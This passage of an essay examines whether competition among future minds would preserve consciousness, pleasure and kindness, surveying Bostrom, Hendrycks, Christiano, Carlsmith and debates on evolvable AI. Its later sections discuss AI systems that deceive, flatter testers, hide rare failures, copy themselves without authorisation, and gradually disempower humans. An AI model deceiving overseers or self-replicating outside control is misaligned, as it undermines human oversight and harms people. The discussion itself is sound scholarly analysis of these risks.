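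Bostrom's agnosticism therefore depends less on the scenarios than on his reasons for thinking that conditions will change. The engineer trusts the bridge because it has carried traffic for years, and would trust it less if the traffic became ten times heavier. Minds and pleasures evolved in animals that reproduced slowly, usually needed mates, and could not copy their brains or divide them into parts for hire. None of this would be true of uploads, so we can infer little from the past record about whether their evolution would increase or reduce value, which supports agnosticism rather than pessimism.

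A prediction would need much more. Hendrycks (2023) attempted one for AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that competition among companies and armed forces will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that he has shown only that AI will meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. AI can meet them and still evolve very differently from wild animals, because engineers copy ideas from rival systems and can replace a whole design at once.

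Boudry and Friederich focus mainly on who does the selecting. Farmers breed animals for docility, and people who buy AI may also prefer obedient systems, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce ruthless machines. But they agree with Hendrycks that very intelligent AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, both in computers and in nature.

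Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN's account of the paper, evolvable AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. *Against the Empire* (2008) draws a different lesson from the same possibility. If acquired traits or random drift mattered more than natural selection, evolution after biology might not resemble Darwinian competition, and nobody could work out its direction from fitness alone.

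Domestication would not prevent the outcomes Bostrom describes, because they do not require selfish machines. An obedient worker that feels nothing would fit the outsourcing scenario, and buyers who wanted cheap, docile labour might well choose it. But as long as the buyers are people, somebody still benefits from the work. To predict an uninhabited society, one would have to show that competitors who devote no resources to enjoyment will outcompete the buyers, and that consciousness uses more resources than it helps to gain. Bostrom supposes both for the sake of the scenario and does not estimate how likely either is.

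## Whether selection would keep consciousness, pleasure and kindness

Competition removes a trait if those who have it do worse than rivals who lack it. Some animals have kept consciousness, enjoyment and affection through a very long period of competition. Future minds could still lose these traits if they stopped being useful, or if something that needed fewer resources could serve the same purpose. The risk differs between traits because each is useful for a different reason.

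### Consciousness

T. H. Huxley doubted that consciousness has any effect. In an 1874 lecture he compared it to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which does nothing to turn the wheels. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. If it is right, selection never favoured consciousness itself, only brain processes that happened to produce it, and a machine that worked differently could do the same things without being conscious.

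Things that help animals, such as eating, mostly feel good, and things that harm them, such as burns, mostly hurt. Spencer explained this by selection, since animals that enjoyed harming themselves would have died out. The psychologist William James pointed out that this explanation works only if feelings affect behaviour. If they didn't, burns could have felt delightful and animals would still have avoided fire. This pattern is good evidence that feelings are useful to animals, though it doesn't show that nothing else could serve the same purpose.

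Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes one function consciousness might have. Most of the brain's specialised processes are unconscious, and information becomes conscious when a workspace of limited capacity broadcasts it to all of them. According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, awareness is a simplified model of the brain's own attention that helps control it. On either theory, selection will keep consciousness as long as the mechanism described is the most efficient way to run a mind. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers might even be conscious if their modules shared a workspace instead of interacting in pairs.

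Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, not with what the system does. According to the theory, a network whose signals travel only forwards has no consciousness, yet a large enough one can match the behaviour of a network with feedback over any fixed number of steps. The philosopher John Searle thought that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. If he was right, there are no conscious beings left in Bostrom's story after the first step, when people upload.

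Unconscious rivals are possible on both of these views, so whether selection would keep consciousness depends on the resources it requires. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues evolved simulated creatures, each with only a few components, that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Integration increased as the creatures adapted, especially when the task required more memory. The researchers thought this was partly because the creatures had so few components. Animals face a similar shortage, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but a company with a warehouse full of chips may not.

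In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests that competition might keep consciousness to a minimum, just as an employer in a ruthless industry gives workers as little holiday as possible and would prefer workers who needed none. But Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every intelligent agent that can model and reflect on itself is conscious. If every such agent is, even a ruthlessly competitive world would contain a great deal of consciousness, and perhaps a great deal of misery.

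### Pleasure, play and the decision to wait

Animals learn to repeat what gives them pleasure, and their young practise fighting and hunting through play, with little danger. Machines can apparently learn without pleasure or play. A program trained by reinforcement learning repeats whatever led to a high score, and engineers can make it explore by adding points for reaching unfamiliar situations. The usefulness of pleasure and play is therefore a weak reason to expect future minds to enjoy themselves.

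A better reason is that those who value enjoyment can postpone it. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they eventually want to do with the resources. A being that wants a universe full of happy people can compete as hard as one that wants a universe full of its own copies, and create the happy people later.

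In the toy contest between copiers and hobbyists, the hobbyists' wealth grew nearly 10,000-fold over 924 generations, even though they spent about 1% of it on enjoyment in each generation. If they had postponed that enjoyment and grown their wealth by 2% per generation like the copiers, each original unit would have become about 88 million units to enjoy, and the copiers would not have become richer relative to them.

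In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied the same idea to a race to settle other galaxies. A civilisation that wanted happy lives could send out probes almost as fast as its rivals', with an added instruction to create those lives once no unclaimed galaxies remained. He estimated that storing the instruction might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Even that delay would eventually matter in endless space, but the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies can be reached.

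Christiano concluded that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors, for example, end up with more money than those who spend early. He called this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future" and expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He was less sure that human values would survive the transition to intelligent machines, and put the chance that they would above 50% but below 90%.

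Value drift is a serious problem for the deferral argument, because people who wait must still want the same things when the waiting ends. For 99% of the patient hobbyists to remain after 924 generations, fewer than about one in 92,000 could become copiers each generation. Christiano thought machines could preserve their values much better than humans, who cannot choose their children's values. But even a perfect copy can later change its mind. Carlsmith warns that agents who begin to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage, so competition could push values in that direction.

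Another danger is that once patient agents start spending their wealth on happiness, a neighbour that is still arming may steal it. This risk depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Carlsmith has met many people who are confident that defence will be easier in space, but he doubts that anyone can know.

Some agents might also never want to stop consuming resources, and Carlsmith calls their values "locust-like". They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wanted only to make paper clips would accept a treaty against such waste because it needs the matter for paper clips, but locusts would refuse because they value consumption itself. Shulman's patient civilisation could match them for most of the race and stop when little was left to win. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value,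 but wanted strong precautions in case defence is difficult. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, but he fears what a government with that much control could do.

Even if patient agents overcame all three dangers, the argument would apply only to long-term aims. Someone who loves dancing wants to dance tonight, and may not care whether anyone dances in a million years. Christiano accepts that people's preferences about their own lives will gradually lose influence. The winners would be those who want enjoyment to exist eventually, and they might have little of it themselves in the meantime. Selection for patience favors good and bad aims equally, so a patient sadist would do just as well, and the result depends on what the winners wanted at the start.

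*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, expresses doubt that people with our values will have unusual influence, or that they would succeed in making the future good if they did. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

The philosopher William MacAskill estimates how good the future will be, not how likely it is to be good. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in his series *Better Futures* (2025), he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from an earlier estimate of less than 1%. The series treats value as a product of several factors, so a low score on one can greatly reduce the total. A future that scored 80% on each of ten such factors would be worth only about 11% of the best one. *Convergence and Compromise*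 compares a nearly ideal future to a small, distant island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless its crew deliberately steers for it.

A future worth 5% of the best possible one could still be far better than the present. Christiano made a similar guess but sounded more cheerful about it. He expected humanity's combined long-term aims to be perhaps ten times worse than his own, by his own standards, and called the difference modest.

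### Kindness between equals

Patience cannot protect kindness in the same way. If the winning strategy involves cruelty, a kind competitor that copies it for a thousand generations will still have done the harm, even if it is kind afterwards. Kindness therefore has to give its holders an advantage during the competition, or at least not put them at too great a disadvantage.

Among animals it often does. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments in which programs met repeatedly and could either cooperate or cheat. A very simple program called "tit for tat" won both. It cooperated at the first meeting and then copied whatever its opponent had done last. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak summarised when selection favours helping, where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* what the other party gains:

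| Mechanism | Condition for helping to spread | Problem when power is very unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting | The weaker side can return too little |
| Reputation | *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | The good opinion of the weak is worth little |
| Kin selection | *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness | The two sides may not be related at all |
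| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | A group may do better without its weak members |

The first two rules assume that both sides can help each other equally. If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the partner 3, and the two have a 90% chance of meeting again, the helper can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units in return, which is more than it gave up. If the weaker partner can return only half a unit, the stronger one loses by helping even when another meeting is certain.

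Unequal power does not always end cooperation. Large predatory fish let small cleaner wrasse swim into their mouths to eat parasites, because they cannot remove the parasites themselves. The weaker partner is safe as long as it offers something the stronger one cannot easily get in another way.

If minds can be copied, kin selection could make them extremely kind, but only to their own copies. Perfect copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour any sacrifice that benefited another copy more than it harmed the helper.

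### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will fail to meet these conditions in their dealings with people:

1. AI systems will meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, and competing companies and armed forces will hand more and more decisions to the most effective ones.
2. Selfish systems will tend to spread fastest. "Selfish" here means that a system's behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.
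3. AIs may help each other, but once they are far more capable than humans they will gain little by helping us.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

He supports the second step by comparing two AI agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever a crime is profitable and easy to hide.

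Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. He thinks it would be "folly" to stake the future on all three. An AI that maximised pleasure, for instance, might replace people with happier machines, which would be a disaster for humanity but would not remove pleasure from the world.

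He calls his conclusion likely, but his detailed story speculative and far from certain. He also criticises technologists who welcome machine successors, including Sutton, for seeming to confuse evolution with progress. He argues that natural selection could trap the machines themselves in endless conflict.

Boudry and Friederich object that people can select AI for obedience, as farmers select animals for docility, which counts against the second step. They accept that breeders can also select for viciousness, as some have with fighting dogs. An AI might hide its selfishness from the people who select it, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from.

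This answer does not cover every kind of deception. Hendrycks points out that people reward AI systems for answers that seem right, which can teach the systems to flatter. This can happen even if the systems do not start out selfish, as long as customers or testers cannot tell a pleasing answer from a true one.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a system did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, about 90% of 10,000-task tests would show no disaster, but ten million uses would produce about 100. They also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, which could be a step toward evolution outside human control. They argue that the possible collapse of society justifies acting on the worst case, but do not say how probable a catastrophe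 is.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that excessive caution does harm too, as when fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and gas. He denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A gene for camouflage spreads because the camouflage works, whereas he thinks a model's future does not depend at all on whether it fools anyone. That claim is too strong, because companies keep and build on the models that customers and testers prefer. His claim that a drive for self-preservation does not come automatically with intelligence is better supported.

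In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and HUN-REN reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system can evolve.

### What happens when people are no longer needed

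Humans could lose out even if every AI were obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses depend on people as workers and customers. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose the income that gives businesses a reason to serve them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

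Competition drives this process too. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and successful AI companies can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. People might stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy or, in a worse outcome, AI operations might outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

Economists usually reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. But this guarantees only that human work will be worth something, not that it will pay for food and housing. Horses could still pull carts after engines became common, but soon there was little work that paid for their feed.

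Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, say it could plausibly end in human extinction, and add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could itself interrupt that progress, since people who lose their jobs can still vote and companies need customers.

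The argument applies most directly to kindness that depends on usefulness, such as the wider sympathies that Wright credited to trade. But people also treat one another well for other reasons. Rich countries spend heavily on caring for people who will never work again, because voters love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have neither reason unless their designers gave them some equivalent.
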